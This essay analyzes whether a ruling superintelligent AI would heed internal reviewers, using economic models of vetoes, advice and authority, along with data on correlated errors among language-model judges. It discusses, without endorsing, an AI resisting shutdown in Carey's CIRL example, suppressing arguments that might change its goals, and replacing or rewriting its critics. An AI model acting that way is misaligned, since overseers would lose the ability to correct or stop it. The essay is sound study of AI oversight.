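| Accepts 90% of the correct ones and no mistaken ones | 19 | 0 | 8.05 |
| Accepts all the correct ones and no mistaken ones | 10 | 0 | 8.5 |

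A veto would give the same result as dropping every plan that draws an objection. Even if the AI never accepts a mistaken objection, letting it weigh advice beats a veto only when a is above 0.8. If a faulty plan causes a loss of 500 units instead of 50, a has to be above 0.98. So for decisions that could do irreversible harm, which matter most under a singleton, advice alone is better than a veto only if the center almost never rejects a correct objection.

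### When the fault is in the judge

The ruling AI has to judge each objection with the beliefs, methods and goals it already has. If the reviewer reports that the climate model underestimates how quickly ice melts, and the AI checks this by running the climate model, the objection will look wrong because the check relies on the estimate being criticized.

The AI can detect many errors of fact without relying on the model in dispute. It can check a sum by a different method, or send an instrument to measure the ice. Where an independent check exists and the AI is willing to use it, a may well be close to 1. Errors of aim are harder because no instrument can measure whether a goal is the right one.

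*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives a small mathematical example. An AI can take a safe action worth 1 to a human, or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. The risky action is therefore worth either 2 or −50. The AI treats the human's instructions as evidence about θ. But there is a 10% chance that the AI's formula has a plus sign instead of the minus. With that error, the AI values the risky action at 2 or 54, both of which are better than 1.

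Nothing the human could tell this faulty AI about θ would change its choice. If the human orders it to shut down, it can only explain the order as one of the occasional mistakes it expects people to make. In 5% of all cases the formula is wrong and θ is 1, and the human loses 50, which lowers the average by 2.5. In the other cases the human gains at most 2, so the average is negative whatever the human does.

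Carey then changed only one thing: the AI had to obey a shutdown order whether or not it agreed. The human can now ask for the safe action and shut the AI down if it does something else. This policy is worth 1 when the formula is right and 0 when it is wrong, or 0.9 on average. The human knows no more than before, and the AI is just as mistaken. The gain disappears if the AI can avoid the point where the human can shut it down.

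Some people doubt that an intelligent machine would stay faulty in this way. In the usual story, an AI meant to make people happy puts everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical associated with pleasure. Loosemore, in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, calls such stories logically incoherent and argues that such a machine would immediately detect the problem in its own design. *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, an essay version of the argument, argues that it is inconsistent to suppose that an AI could be intelligent enough to be unstoppable and still have such a strange idea of benevolence.

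*Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* replies on behalf of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. Yudkowsky expects the AI to hear people's protests and correctly conclude that they don't want the drip, and he doesn't expect it to be certain of its conclusions. But its goal is their happiness, as its makers defined it, so it would treat their wishes only as a fact about the world. This seems to me the stronger argument against the idea that errors of aim correct themselves, since an AI can notice that people disagree with its goal without having a reason to give it up.

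An AI that was uncertain about its goals would have such a reason. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* finds that refining one's values can bring substantial expected benefits, even in situations of extreme conflict. But the AI has to be uncertain about the part that is wrong. Carey's AI was uncertain about θ but not about the sign in its formula. Carey points out that an AI would need to be uncertain about everything that could matter, which would be computationally intractable. Goertzel accepted a similar limit when he admitted that his machine might misinterpret its instruction to be open-minded, and then interpret all its other goals with a closed mind.

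### Blind spots that critic and judge share

A majority vote among copies draws on an old result about juries. If each juror is more likely to be right than wrong, and they make their mistakes independently, the majority of a very large jury is almost certain to be right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* rejects as untenable the conclusion that huge groups are infallible. One reason is that jurors in a trial all hear the same evidence. Dietrich and List's *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* analyzes this case. If the evidence is misleading, adding jurors does not help. Fresh copies of an AI would share both their evidence and the mind that interprets it.

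Present AI models show how large this problem can be. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had language models judge which of two answers was better and compared their verdicts with trusted ones. They then measured the correlation ρ between the errors of each pair of judges, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. A group of n judges provides about as much independent evidence as

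n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

judges who err independently. Five small models, each prompted in two different ways, made up a group of ten judges. For this group ρ was 0.21, so the ten judges were worth about 3.5. Three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right 91% to 93% of the time. But ρ for this group was 0.56, and the three made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors had been independent. With ρ at that level, the formula never rises above 1.8, even for a million judges. It measures how much information the votes carry and does not directly predict how often the majority will be right.

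This also affects d. Two reviewers who each miss 10% of errors would together miss only 1% if their misses were independent, but about 6% if their misses had a correlation of 0.56.

Other studies broadly agree. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more similar errors among accurate models and among models from the same developer. In the data from Hossain and colleagues, however, sharing a developer made little difference among leading models. Using a different kind of AI may not avoid the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built specifically to make decisions, and the language models also made nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. Part of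 that overlap may come from disagreement among the human raters who supplied the correct answers.

A singleton could deliberately build reviewers that think differently. When Hossain and colleagues added five small models to a group of six leading ones, the independent evidence roughly doubled, and the majority's accuracy rose from 90% to 91.5%. The small models were right only about two-thirds of the time on their own, but they made different mistakes. Such reviewers help find errors, but their objections are harder to accept. If a ruling AI heard an objection from a much weaker reviewer and could not see the problem itself, it would have good reason to think the reviewer was wrong.

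### Arguments the center avoids

Finnveden and colleagues also consider what an institution might do if some argument kept changing its copies' values, or kept causing disagreements they could not resolve. It could stop them from thinking about the argument. If it had to decide something in the meantime, it could choose an option that was not the best but definitely not catastrophic. It could then build simple AI systems to recognize the argument and keep it away from everyone else. At the extreme, it could halt progress in philosophy, and a set of values that would not survive reflection might last because nobody was reflecting. They present this as something an institution could do, and hope that few would do it.

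The cautious option might work well for the climate plan. If the copies could not agree about the ice sheet, the AI might leave the aircraft on the ground without admitting that its model was wrong. But this depends on what the AI counts as a catastrophe. An AI that cared only about the average temperature would not count a failed monsoon. And if the climate was already heading for a tipping point, leaving the aircraft on the ground might be the catastrophic choice.

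Good's theorem does not rule out this kind of avoidance, because it applies only to a planner that expects to use new information in pursuit of its present goals. An AI that expects an argument to change its goals expects to pursue something else afterward, which is a loss by its present standards. So it could want to hear that its climate model was wrong and still have a reason to avoid hearing that it was wrong to care only about temperature. A filter that removed such arguments would reduce a to zero for the errors of aim that the AI was least able to find by itself.

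### Whether a superintelligence would err

All this matters less if a superintelligence hardly ever makes mistakes. *Superintelligent AI will make mistakes*, a post on LessWrong, argues that it would make them, because practical skill comes largely from trying things and failing, and nobody has experience of something radically new. A superintelligence working at the limit of its abilities might therefore kill everyone by accident, perhaps through a mistake in very advanced physics. It could make mistakes and still be powerful. One commenter remarked that the mistake in Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem does not make humans any less superior to chimpanzees in a conflict.

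Another commenter replied that an extremely intelligent mind would make almost no mistakes. It could replace trial and error with simulation, modeling atoms to simulate molecules, then cells, people and eventually the world. Because the simulation would consist of huge numbers of identical parts, it would need surprisingly little data. The one exception the commenter allowed was that an AI cannot simulate a mind smarter than itself without building it. A third commenter thought that existing data contain much more practical knowledge than people have extracted.

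Nobody can settle this by experiment yet, but even very rare errors add up for a ruler that lasts. If a singleton made a thousand irreversible decisions a year and got one in a million wrong, it would make about a thousand such mistakes in a million years. With the illustrative chance of 0.27, advice would correct about 270 of them. Even that number may be too high, because a more capable AI would already have caught the errors it could easily recognize, leaving those its own methods tend to miss.

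A good record could also make the AI harder to persuade. With the values used for the imaginary plans, an AI should drop a plan if it thinks the chance of a fault is above one in six. If it first puts that chance at one in ten, an objection from its reviewers raises it to one in two, and the AI drops the plan. If it first puts the chance at one in 10,000, the same objection raises it only to about nine in 10,000, and the AI goes ahead. That is the right decision if the AI really is that reliable, but an overconfident AI would also go ahead. On his website, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio (2024) lists confidently wrong predictions about catastrophic harm among the things humanity must avoid from a superintelligence.

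## Third view: internal critics can enforce if they hold decision rights

People who hold the third view agree that a ruling AI might reject a correct objection, so they want some objections to take effect without its agreement. They think a critic inside the system can have the power to enforce an objection, as a court does when it stops a government's policy. If the reviewer of the climate plan controlled the aircraft, the reviewer could keep them on the ground however firmly the ruling AI believed in its climate model.

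### Madison's departments

James Madison (1788) made the best-known case for building enforcement into a government during the campaign to ratify the US Constitution. In *The Federalist 51*, he concluded that outside safeguards would not keep the branches of government in their places, so the branches would have to restrain one another.

Madison thought each branch needed "a will of its own", so its members should have as little say as possible in choosing the members of the others. He allowed an exception for judges, because they need special qualifications and, with a job for life, soon stop feeling dependent on whoever appointed them. The branches should not control one another's pay either. If the legislature could cut the judges' salaries, their independence in everything else would be "merely nominal". Officeholders would also need the legal means to resist the other branches and a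 personal motive for using them.

By these standards, reviewers would have no independence if the ruling AI chose them, trained them and allotted their computing power, which is the nearest thing they have to pay. Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz (1986), in *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems*, also found that the quality of managers varies more over time when the power to appoint them is more centralized. A very capable person at the top of such a system does a great deal of good by choosing well, and presumably a poor one does a great deal of harm. A ruling AI that picked its own reviewers would then tend to have the best ones when its own judgment was good and it needed them least.

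Madison wrote that no controls would be necessary "if angels were to govern men". Supporters of the second view are in effect hoping for such a ruler. But a ruler with perfect motives could still misjudge how quickly ice melts, so Madison's remark applies better to errors of aim than to errors of fact. He also considered dependence on the people the main control on government and called his internal arrangements "auxiliary precautions", whereas a ruling AI would have the internal arrangements but no elections.

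### What the center could hand over

The table lists, from weakest to strongest, six powers that a center could give its critics. Each imitates a pressure that outsiders exert on governments and firms today.

| Power | Outside pressure it imitates | What the climate reviewer could do |
|---|---|---|
| To see everything | A lender's inspection of the books | Read the plan, the data and the AI's own reasoning |
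| To publish | A foreign press that the government cannot close | Tell everyone that the climate model is wrong |
| To delay | A rival able to slow a project | Ground the aircraft for a year |
| To veto | A rival able to stop a project | Ground the aircraft until it withdraws its objection |
| To withhold resources or labor | Exit and bankruptcy | Refuse to supply fuel, particles or crews |
| To replace the top-level process | Electoral defeat or conquest | Put a different AI in charge |

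The ruling AI can still go ahead with a plan after critics have seen it and published their objections. Seeing the plan matters, though, because a reviewer with a veto may approve a faulty plan if it sees only what the AI prepares for it. Publishing objections can stop the plan, but only if the people who read them run the airfields and refuse to launch.

Delay is the weakest power that binds the AI. Grounding the aircraft for a year would give the reviewer time to send instruments to the ice and to repeat an objection that the AI had read carelessly. It would not help if the AI had understood the objection and rejected it, because the aircraft would take off when the year ended.

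A veto would keep the aircraft grounded. Control of resources goes further, because a reviewer who controls the fuel can also stop flights that the AI never submitted for review. But neither power corrects a failure to act. If the AI wrongly decided to leave dangerous warming alone, the reviewer would have nothing to block. And an AI that optimized only the average temperature could respond to each veto with a new plan that ruined the monsoon in some other way. In these cases, the reviewer would need the power to replace the AI, or at least to act without its permission.

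### The right to decide and control over decisions

A decision right does not always give its holder control. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. For example, a president has formal authority over the whole executive branch but real authority over only a few of its decisions.

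In their model, a boss and a subordinate each try to find out what several possible projects are worth. The boss succeeds with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. If the boss succeeds, she chooses the project she likes best. If only the subordinate succeeds, he proposes his own favorite and she accepts it, because choosing blindly could be worse. He therefore has real authority with probability

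(1 − E) × e

without having any formal authority. An overloaded boss, who has little time to inform herself, loses control in this way while keeping all her rights.

An advisory reviewer could gain the same influence over a ruling AI that had too much to read. But the AI could run more copies of itself until it had studied everything, and the reviewer's influence would disappear as E approached 1. This doesn't harm the boss in the model, because she is always right about the projects once she has informed herself. The AI behind the climate plan mistakenly believes it has informed itself, and it would overrule the reviewer as confidently as a boss who really knew. The reviewer therefore needs formal authority most when the AI is most sure of its own analysis.

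Aghion and Tirole also found that subordinates work harder when nobody can overrule them. Suppose the boss's favorite project is worth half as much to the subordinate, on average, as his own favorite, and the boss has an 80% chance of learning about the projects whether or not she can overrule him. Learning about them himself then raises his expected gain by 20% of his favorite project's value to him if she can overrule him, and by 60% if she cannot. A machine reviewer may not get discouraged like this. Experiments that vary a reviewer's authority can test whether it does.

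Subordinates may also keep quiet when their aims differ enough from the boss's, because anything they tell her makes it more likely that she will inform herself and overrule them. This matters for errors of aim, because a reviewer probably needs somewhat different aims from the ruling AI's to notice that the AI's goal is wrong. If the reviewer also wanted to get its way, an advisory role would give it a reason to withhold information.

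In their account, however, a boss delegates decisions that matter little to her, or those on which she trusts the subordinate to want what she wants. Firms often let their divisions handle purchasing and manufacturing while headquarters keeps control of long-term investment. A ruling AI that followed the same logic would be much more willing to delegate the choice of paint for the aircraft than the decision to launch them. The third view therefore depends on somebody else allocating the important decision rights, most likely the AI's makers before the AI rules.

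Aghion and Tirole describe an intermediate arrangement in which the boss can take back a delegated decision but is penalized for it, as a president can be by impeachment. Suppose the ruling AI lost 20 units of whatever it cares about each time it overrode a veto. It would respect a veto on a plan worth 10 units but override one on a plan worth 1,000, so the reviewer would prevail only in small disputes.

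Even the irrevocable grant of decision rights that Aghion and Tirole allow for may be impossible. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999) argue in *Informal Authority in Organizations* that a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision, so formal authority exists only at the top. Within a country, courts can enforce a contract or charter that gives someone a right against the boss, but a singleton has no court above it. Whether its center could bind itself without one is a separate problem.

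### One approval or two

Madison wanted separate branches because he distrusted the motives of the people in them. A second decision-maker can also help when everyone has the same goal but some people are mistaken. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) models organizations in which people sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones, and the way an organization combines their judgments affects how those errors add up.

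Suppose the ruling AI and a reviewer judge plans independently, and each passes 80% of the good plans and 30% of the bad ones. If a plan needs both approvals, 64% of good plans pass (0.8 × 0.8) and only 9% of bad ones (0.3 × 0.3). Sah and Stiglitz call this a hierarchy. In a polyarchy, either one can approve a plan alone, so a plan is blocked only if both reject it. Then 96% of good plans pass, but so do 51% of bad ones.

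Which arrangement is better depends on how much a bad plan loses. The table again uses 1,000 imaginary plans, of which 900 are good and gain 10 units each. The judges here are less reliable than the reviewers in the earlier example.

| Who must approve | Good plans passed | Bad plans passed | Value per plan if a bad one loses 50 | Value per plan if a bad one loses 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 80% | 30% | 5.70 | −7.80 |
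| Both judges | 64% | 9% | 5.31 | 1.26 |
| Either judge | 96% | 51% | 6.09 | −16.86 |

When a bad plan loses 50 units, a veto does more harm than good, and the best rule lets either judge approve a plan alone. The veto becomes worthwhile once a bad plan loses more than about 69 units. At 500 units, requiring both approvals is the only rule that does better than rejecting every plan. These results support giving a second judge a veto over irreversible actions, but not over everyday decisions, where it would mostly get in the way.

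Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, extended the comparison to n judges, at least k of whom must approve. If each approves a plan with probability p, independently of the others, the plan passes with probability

Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to n

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j judges out of n. The best k depends partly on the ratio of what bad plans would cost in total to what good plans would gain. If this ratio is 1 and the judges are as likely to reject a good plan as to pass a bad one, a simple majority is best. If the ratio is above 1 and the judges tend to err by passing bad plans, the rule should be stricter than a majority. With a loss of 500 units the ratio is 5.6, so both conditions hold in the example.

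Adding judges greatly reduces both kinds of error. If 25 of these rather poor judges decided together and 14 had to approve, more than 99% of good plans would pass and less than 1% of bad ones. Sah and Stiglitz observed that organizations could easily reach perfect decisions if evaluating a project cost nothing. A hierarchy saves on evaluations by sending the second judge only the plans the first approved, here 750 instead of 1,000. An AI that can copy its reviewers with few resources might have little need to save on evaluations.

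### When both judges make the same mistake

These calculations assume that the judges err independently. If their approvals have a correlation of ρ, the chance that both approve the same plan is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

For the three leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested, the correlation between errors was 0.56. At that correlation, the two judges would both pass 21% of bad plans instead of 9%. Of every 30 bad plans that the first judge passes, the veto would stop about nine instead of 21. It would also block fewer good plans, but when a bad plan loses 500 units, the value per plan falls from 1.26 to −3.81, and the AI would do better to abandon all its plans.

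A weaker reviewer that thinks differently might work better. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small ones. Suppose that a small model passes two-thirds of good plans and one-third of bad ones, and that the ruling AI needs its approval. Together they would pass 55% of good plans and 12% of bad ones, for a value of −0.84. That is still a loss, but a much smaller one than with a more capable reviewer that shares the AI's blind spots. With a veto, the small model also wouldn't need to persuade an AI that had good reason to trust itself more.

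The number of reviewers needed to block a plan also matters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions and found that those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. The majority was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, but at least one model was right on 98.4%. If blocking a plan required a majority, the one reviewer that had found the fault would often be outvoted. But if any one of 15 independent judges could block a plan, and each passed 80% of good plans, fewer than 4% of good plans would survive, so a ruling AI with hundreds of reviewers could not sensibly give them all a veto.

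### Workers who have to believe in the plan

The people who carry out a plan have some power that nobody grants them, because they can work badly. *Optimal Dissent in Organizations* (Landier, Sraer and Thesmar, 2005) models a manager who chooses between two projects and a worker who carries out the choice. Only one project is right, and each is equally likely to be right beforehand. The manager has private evidence that points to the right project with a probability α above one half, but she also has a favorite. The project succeeds only if it is the right one and the worker makes an effort. He makes the effort only if his benefit from success, multiplied by the chance that the project is right, exceeds the burden of the effort.

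Suppose that α is 0.7 and the evidence points away from the manager's favorite project. She values success with her favorite at 3 and success with the other project at 1. A worker who trusts that her orders follow the evidence makes an effort 90% of the time on a project he likes and 50% of the time on one he dislikes. If he shares her taste, ordering her favorite is worth 0.81 to her (0.3 × 0.9 × 3) and following the evidence is worth 0.35 (0.7 × 0.5 × 1), so she orders her favorite. If he prefers the other project, the two values become 0.45 and 0.63, so she follows the evidence.

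The worker never argues with the manager, and he knows less than she does. He influences her because she expects him to put in less effort if she orders the project he dislikes. His reluctance also makes her orders more credible, since he could learn nothing about which project is right from a manager who always ordered her favorite. But reluctant workers also put less effort into the project she likes, even when it is the right choice. Landier and colleagues concluded that the best level of dissent is higher when the manager knows much more than the workers. But a manager with extremely good evidence follows it even without dissent, because she expects her favorite to fail when the evidence is against it. With α at 0.95, the manager in the example would follow the evidence even if the worker shared her taste.

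Landier and colleagues mention some evidence that companies performed better when more of their top executives had been in place before the chief executive arrived. This fits Madison's advice about appointments. They acknowledge other explanations; for example, these executives may be more willing to warn the board.

In the model, the firm's owner decides how much the workers will disagree with the manager. A ruling AI would be both owner and manager. It could staff the climate project with copies of the AI that designed the project, which would share the designer's preferences from the start. Or it could rewrite its workers so that they no longer minded effort. They would then work equally hard on every project, and in the example with α at 0.7 the manager would again order her favorite. The AI might also be able to read its workers' internal computations, whereas the model's manager cannot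 observe effort. The mechanism would survive only if something stopped the AI from replacing or rewriting its workers, so their power to hold back effort would need as much protection as a veto.

A far-sighted AI might keep some skeptical workers to make itself pay attention to evidence. But if it could replace them at any time, it would probably do so when it was most convinced they were wrong.

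Wolf Tivy, in Palladium's *God Hates Singletons*, doubts that any ruler could eliminate dissent this thoroughly. Tivy argues that minds and states are only ever partly unified, and mostly while they act together against outside resistance. A large system has to create specialized parts, such as armies, intelligence agencies and industries, which develop their own interests even if they agree on ultimate values. It also has to test rival ideas by building them. For example, once industrial and ecological ways of producing things both exist, their supporters compete for land and resources. Without an outside enemy to make these factions cooperate, Tivy expects them to fight one another until the would-be singleton loses both its unity and its values.

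If Tivy is right, a ruling AI would face opposition even if no one gave its critics rights. But factions fight for their own interests, and the one with the correct climate model might lose. Madison's branches also act from ambition, but the constitution gives them ways to oppose one another without going to war. An AI's factions would need something similar before their conflicts could correct many errors.

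The evidence that such factions must arise is limited and comes mainly from human minds and institutions, together with mathematical results such as Gödel's incompleteness theorems. Those theorems restrict what a formal system can prove about itself, but they do not show that a system will split into opposing factions. Finnveden and colleagues proposed having fresh copies check the values of older ones to prevent this kind of drift. Nobody has tested either idea on an AI that governs anything.

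### Who corrects the critics

A reviewer who can stop the center can also stop it by mistake. In the example with two independent judges, requiring the second approval blocks 16 more good plans out of every hundred. A higher reviewer could correct the first one, but would also need someone to correct them, and so on without end.

Madison's solution was to have offices check one another, so that none had to be the final judge of the others. For instance, the climate reviewer could ground the aircraft, and the ruling AI could appeal to a panel that had learned about the climate from different data. The panel could lift the veto but could not launch anything itself. A mistake by any one of the three would then be easier to correct than a mistake by a reviewer with the last word.

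Madison also feared that a president with an "absolute negative", the power to block any law, would be too timid to use it in ordinary times and might abuse it treacherously in extraordinary ones. An AI reviewer with an absolute veto could abuse it by blocking every plan until the ruling AI gave it more computing power. Madison suggested instead giving part of the stronger branch reasons to support the weaker one.

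Narrow powers also limit the damage a reviewer can do, because a reviewer who can only veto projects cannot start a disastrous one. This is less reassuring if the ice sheet is already close to its tipping point, since a mistaken veto or a long delay could then do irreversible harm too.

The power to replace the ruling AI carries the greatest risk. If reviewers could use it whenever they disagreed with the AI, they would be choosing the world's ruler, and their own mistaken goals would matter as much as the AI's did. Rules could restrict when reviewers may act, or require several independent groups to agree. These restrictions would make a wrongful replacement less likely, but they would also make a justified one harder. Sah and Stiglitz found the same trade-off in approving projects.

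### Whether the ruler still rules

The other main objection is that a singleton is by definition the highest authority, so it apparently stops being one if its critics can enforce their conclusions. If reviewers can ground the aircraft against the ruling AI's wishes, the AI is no longer the highest authority on that question. If it can take that power back whenever it likes, it is still the highest authority, but the reviewers' power was never binding.

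This follows if the singleton is the ruling AI alone. But Bostrom wrote that a singleton "need not be monolithic", and that its inhabitants or their elected representatives could decide its goals. In his broad sense of agency, even a shared set of values, together with everyone who holds them, could count as one. So the singleton could be the AI, the reviewers and the rules that connect them. No outsider could threaten this arrangement, but the ruling AI would hold only some of its powers, and the center would include the reviewers.

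The AI and its reviewers would still have to settle on one decision and carry it out. If each controlled half the world's machines and they fought whenever they disagreed, they would be two rival powers and could not solve the coordination problems that make a singleton attractive. A government whose branches often block one another can still collect taxes and keep the peace as long as the branches all accept the procedure for settling disputes.

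On this reading, supporters of the third view are proposing that no single AI be supreme, rather than that a supreme AI accept correction. That brings them close to the first view, since both rely on somebody who can act against the decision-maker's will. The two views differ on whether that somebody has to be outside the system.

No internal critic can correct an error that the whole arrangement shares. If a ruling AI and its reviewers had all learned about ice from the same faulty measurements, the aircraft would still take off even if every one of them held a veto. Madison met a similar problem when he asked what would protect a minority if most of the citizens united against it. He preferred a large republic with so many different interests that an unjust majority would rarely form. The alternative was a hereditary or self-appointed ruler, independent of the majority, but he thought such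 a ruler might just as easily take the majority's side. For a ruling AI and its reviewers, the equivalent of Madison's many interests would be many different ways of thinking.

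## When a decision-maker heeds someone it can ignore: three models

People who expect the ruling AI to ignore its reviewer tend to imagine that the two want different things, while those who expect it to listen imagine that both want the same thing and the reviewer has noticed something the AI missed. Economists and political scientists have modeled how much a difference in aims matters when one side can overrule the other. Three of their models are simple enough to work through with numbers.

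### A complaint backed by a threat to leave

*An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder, 2017) turns Hirschman's account of leaving and complaining into a game between a government and a citizen. The government has just taken something from her, for instance through a new tax, and the model sets the value of what it took at 1. She can leave (which can also mean voting for another party), complain, or put up with the loss. If she complains, the government either gives back what it took or ignores her. If it ignores her, she chooses again between leaving and staying.

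E is what leaving is worth to her, on a scale where putting up with the loss is worth 0. The burden of complaining is c, which might be an afternoon of writing letters or a prison sentence. L is what the government gains from keeping her loyal, for example through her vote or her investments.

| What happens | Citizen's payoff | Government's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| She leaves at once | E | 1 |
| She puts up with the loss | 0 | 1 + L |
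| She complains and the government gives way | 1 − c | L |
| She complains, it ignores her and she leaves | E − c | 1 |
| She complains, it ignores her and she stays | −c | 1 + L |

Each side can foresee what the other will do next, so the game can be solved by working backward from the last move. Suppose that complaining costs her 0.2, leaving is worth 0.3 to her, and her loyalty is worth 1.5 to the government. If the government ignored her complaint, she would leave, because leaving would give her 0.1 and staying would give her −0.2. The government would then get 1. It gets 1.5 by giving way, so it gives way. She can foresee this, so she complains and gets 0.8, more than the 0.3 she would get by leaving at once.

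Now suppose that leaving is worth −0.1 and everything else is the same. If she complained and the government ignored her, she would stay, because her payoff would be −0.2 if she stayed and −0.3 if she left. The government could then keep both her loyalty and what it took, for a payoff of 2.5 instead of 1.5, so it would ignore her. Complaining would lower her payoff by 0.2 without changing what the government does, so she stays silent.

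In the last case, leaving is again worth 0.3 to her, but her loyalty is worth only 0.5 to the government. She would leave if the government ignored her, but it would ignore her anyway, because it gets 1 by losing her and only 0.5 by giving way. She therefore leaves without complaining.

A complaint works in this game only if the citizen can credibly threaten to leave (E is above 0) and the government values her loyalty more than what it took (L is above 1). Even when both conditions hold, she leaves without complaining if leaving is worth more than 1 − c, as when wealthy parents who could have forced a public school to improve send their children to a private one.

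Hirschman had in mind organizations that decline by accident, but Clark and colleagues assume that the government caused the harm on purpose. The government therefore learns nothing about the harm from the citizen's complaint, and all that matters is whether she can punish it for ignoring her.

The climate reviewer would fail both conditions. It has nowhere to go, and the ruling AI hardly needs it because the AI can start another copy. L is then only what the AI loses by replacing the reviewer, perhaps 0.01. Suppose the AI's makers had given the reviewer a right to stop working, and that stopping was worth 0.3 to the reviewer. If going ahead with the plan is worth 1 to the AI, the AI would still ignore the objection, because it would lose so little by letting the reviewer stop and starting a new one.

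Copies might do better together. Because they think alike, they might all stop work over the same plan, without the trouble human strikers have organizing. L would then be the value of having any reviewers of that kind, which could be more than 1 to an AI that relied on them. The AI could build reviewers of a different kind, so the strength of this threat depends on how long that would take.

### What silence means

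Clark and colleagues extended the game by letting the government first decide whether to take the benefit. A government that needs the citizen and knows she can leave takes nothing, so she has no reason to complain. A government that doesn't need her takes the benefit whether or not she can leave. Both the most powerful and the least powerful citizens are therefore silent. If a ruling AI's reviewers never objected, they might be powerless, or the AI might be avoiding any plan they would oppose.

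Silence can also hide how much a government depends on its people. Most East Germans put up with their government for decades, and observers thought it was stable and fairly independent of them. In May 1989 Hungary opened its border with Austria, which gave East Germans a way out. Many began to protest, and the government eventually opened the Berlin Wall. Clark and colleagues take this as evidence that the government had needed its citizens' support all along.

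In the original game, a citizen complains only when she knows it will work. The model can explain complaints that governments ignore only if the citizen wrongly believes that the government depends on her. A government that isn't sure whether she can leave may also give way to be safe. A reviewer could try to exploit the same uncertainty by bluffing, but an AI able to read its reviewers' internal computations would probably not be fooled.

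### When nobody can leave

An important objection to this model is that it assumes people can organize. Clark and colleagues set aside the problem of getting many people to act together so they could study what happens once it is solved. But how easily people can leave also affects whether they organize. People who can easily leave a neighborhood or a school have less reason to spend time improving it, while people who are stuck there get to know one another and have more to gain from a campaign. A government that multiplies the price of water may provoke a revolt because people have no alternative. On this account, a government is most responsive when leaving is either very easy or nearly impossible, and least responsive in between.

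The model's government also knows exactly how its policy affects people. A real government may not know how large a tax increase people can bear, and the first signs of protest can give it a reason to back down long before anyone could overthrow it.

People who can't leave may still have influence, either by threatening the decision-maker or by informing it. Citizens who organize can eventually rebel, strike or vote, so their protest works through a threat. The climate reviewer can't make such a threat unless the AI depends on its work. But it can inform the AI, and that may be enough if the AI would rather not cause the damage the reviewer describes.

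*A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* (Gehlbach 2006) treats voice in Hirschman's theory as the members' capacity to take part in setting policy. Voice is costly, but it gives members a share of what the organization gains by keeping them. Suppose an organization would lose 10 units if its members left and would give up 4 by adopting a policy good enough to keep them. It gains 6 by preventing their exit, and voice gets the members part of that 6. The organization's leaders can also choose to suppress voice or exit. This kind of voice is closer to a decision right than to a complaint, but it still depends on exit, because there would be no gain to share if the members could not leave.

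### Advice from someone who wants a little more

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an adviser who knows something the decision-maker needs to know, but who disagrees somewhat with the decision-maker about what to do. Economists call such advice cheap talk because the messages carry no penalty and bind nobody.

Suppose the ruling AI must decide how far to scale back the climate plan, from 0 (go ahead in full) to 1 (cancel it). It wants a cut of t, the amount that best serves its purposes, but it knows only that t is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. The reviewer knows t but is more cautious and wants a cut of t + b. Each one's loss is the square of the difference between the actual cut and the cut it wanted. Both know b, which economists call the adviser's bias.

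If the AI believed every report, the reviewer would report t + b to get the cut it wanted. If the AI allowed for this by subtracting b, the reviewer would add 2b. An exact report therefore can't be trusted, but a vaguer one can. Suppose the reviewer says only whether t is below or above some cutoff x. If it is below, the AI's best guess is the middle of the lower range, x/2, and if it is above, the best guess is (1 + x)/2. At the cutoff itself, the reviewer must be indifferent between the two messages, so the cut it wants has to lie halfway between these guesses:

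x + b = ½ [x/2 + (1 + x)/2]

This gives x = ½ − 2b. A game theory lecture on MIT OpenCourseWare explains why the lower range must be shorter. If the cutoff were in the middle, a reviewer seeing a value just below it would be tempted to say "high". Lengthening the upper range makes the AI's response to "high" so large that even a cautious reviewer finds it excessive when t is low.

The reviewer could use more than two messages, with the same condition holding at every cutoff. Each range then has to be longer than the one below it by 4b, so only a limited number will fit between 0 and 1. Dean (2017), in *Cheap Talk*, derives the limit. The number of distinguishable messages is the largest N for which

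2N(N − 1)b < 1

With a bias of 0.05, the left side is 0.6 for three messages and 1.2 for four, so the reviewer can send three. These messages mean that t is between 0 and 0.13, between 0.13 and 0.47, or above 0.47, and the AI responds by cutting the plan by about 7%, 30% or 73%. With a bias of 0.25, the left side is exactly 1 for two messages, so the reviewer can only send the same message every time, which conveys no information.

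The most alarming of the three messages is also the vaguest, so a ruling AI would get the least precise advice about its worst plans. A cautious reviewer can credibly say that almost nothing is wrong, but when it reports a serious fault, the AI can't tell whether to halve the plan or cancel it.

### Listening or letting the adviser decide

Under the same assumptions, if the AI let the reviewer choose the cut, the reviewer would choose t + b, and the AI's loss would always be b squared. The table compares this with the AI's average loss when it hears the most informative advice possible and then decides for itself.

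| Bias b | Distinguishable messages | AI's average loss if it listens and decides | AI's loss if the reviewer decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.0159 | 0.0025 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.0308 | 0.0100 |
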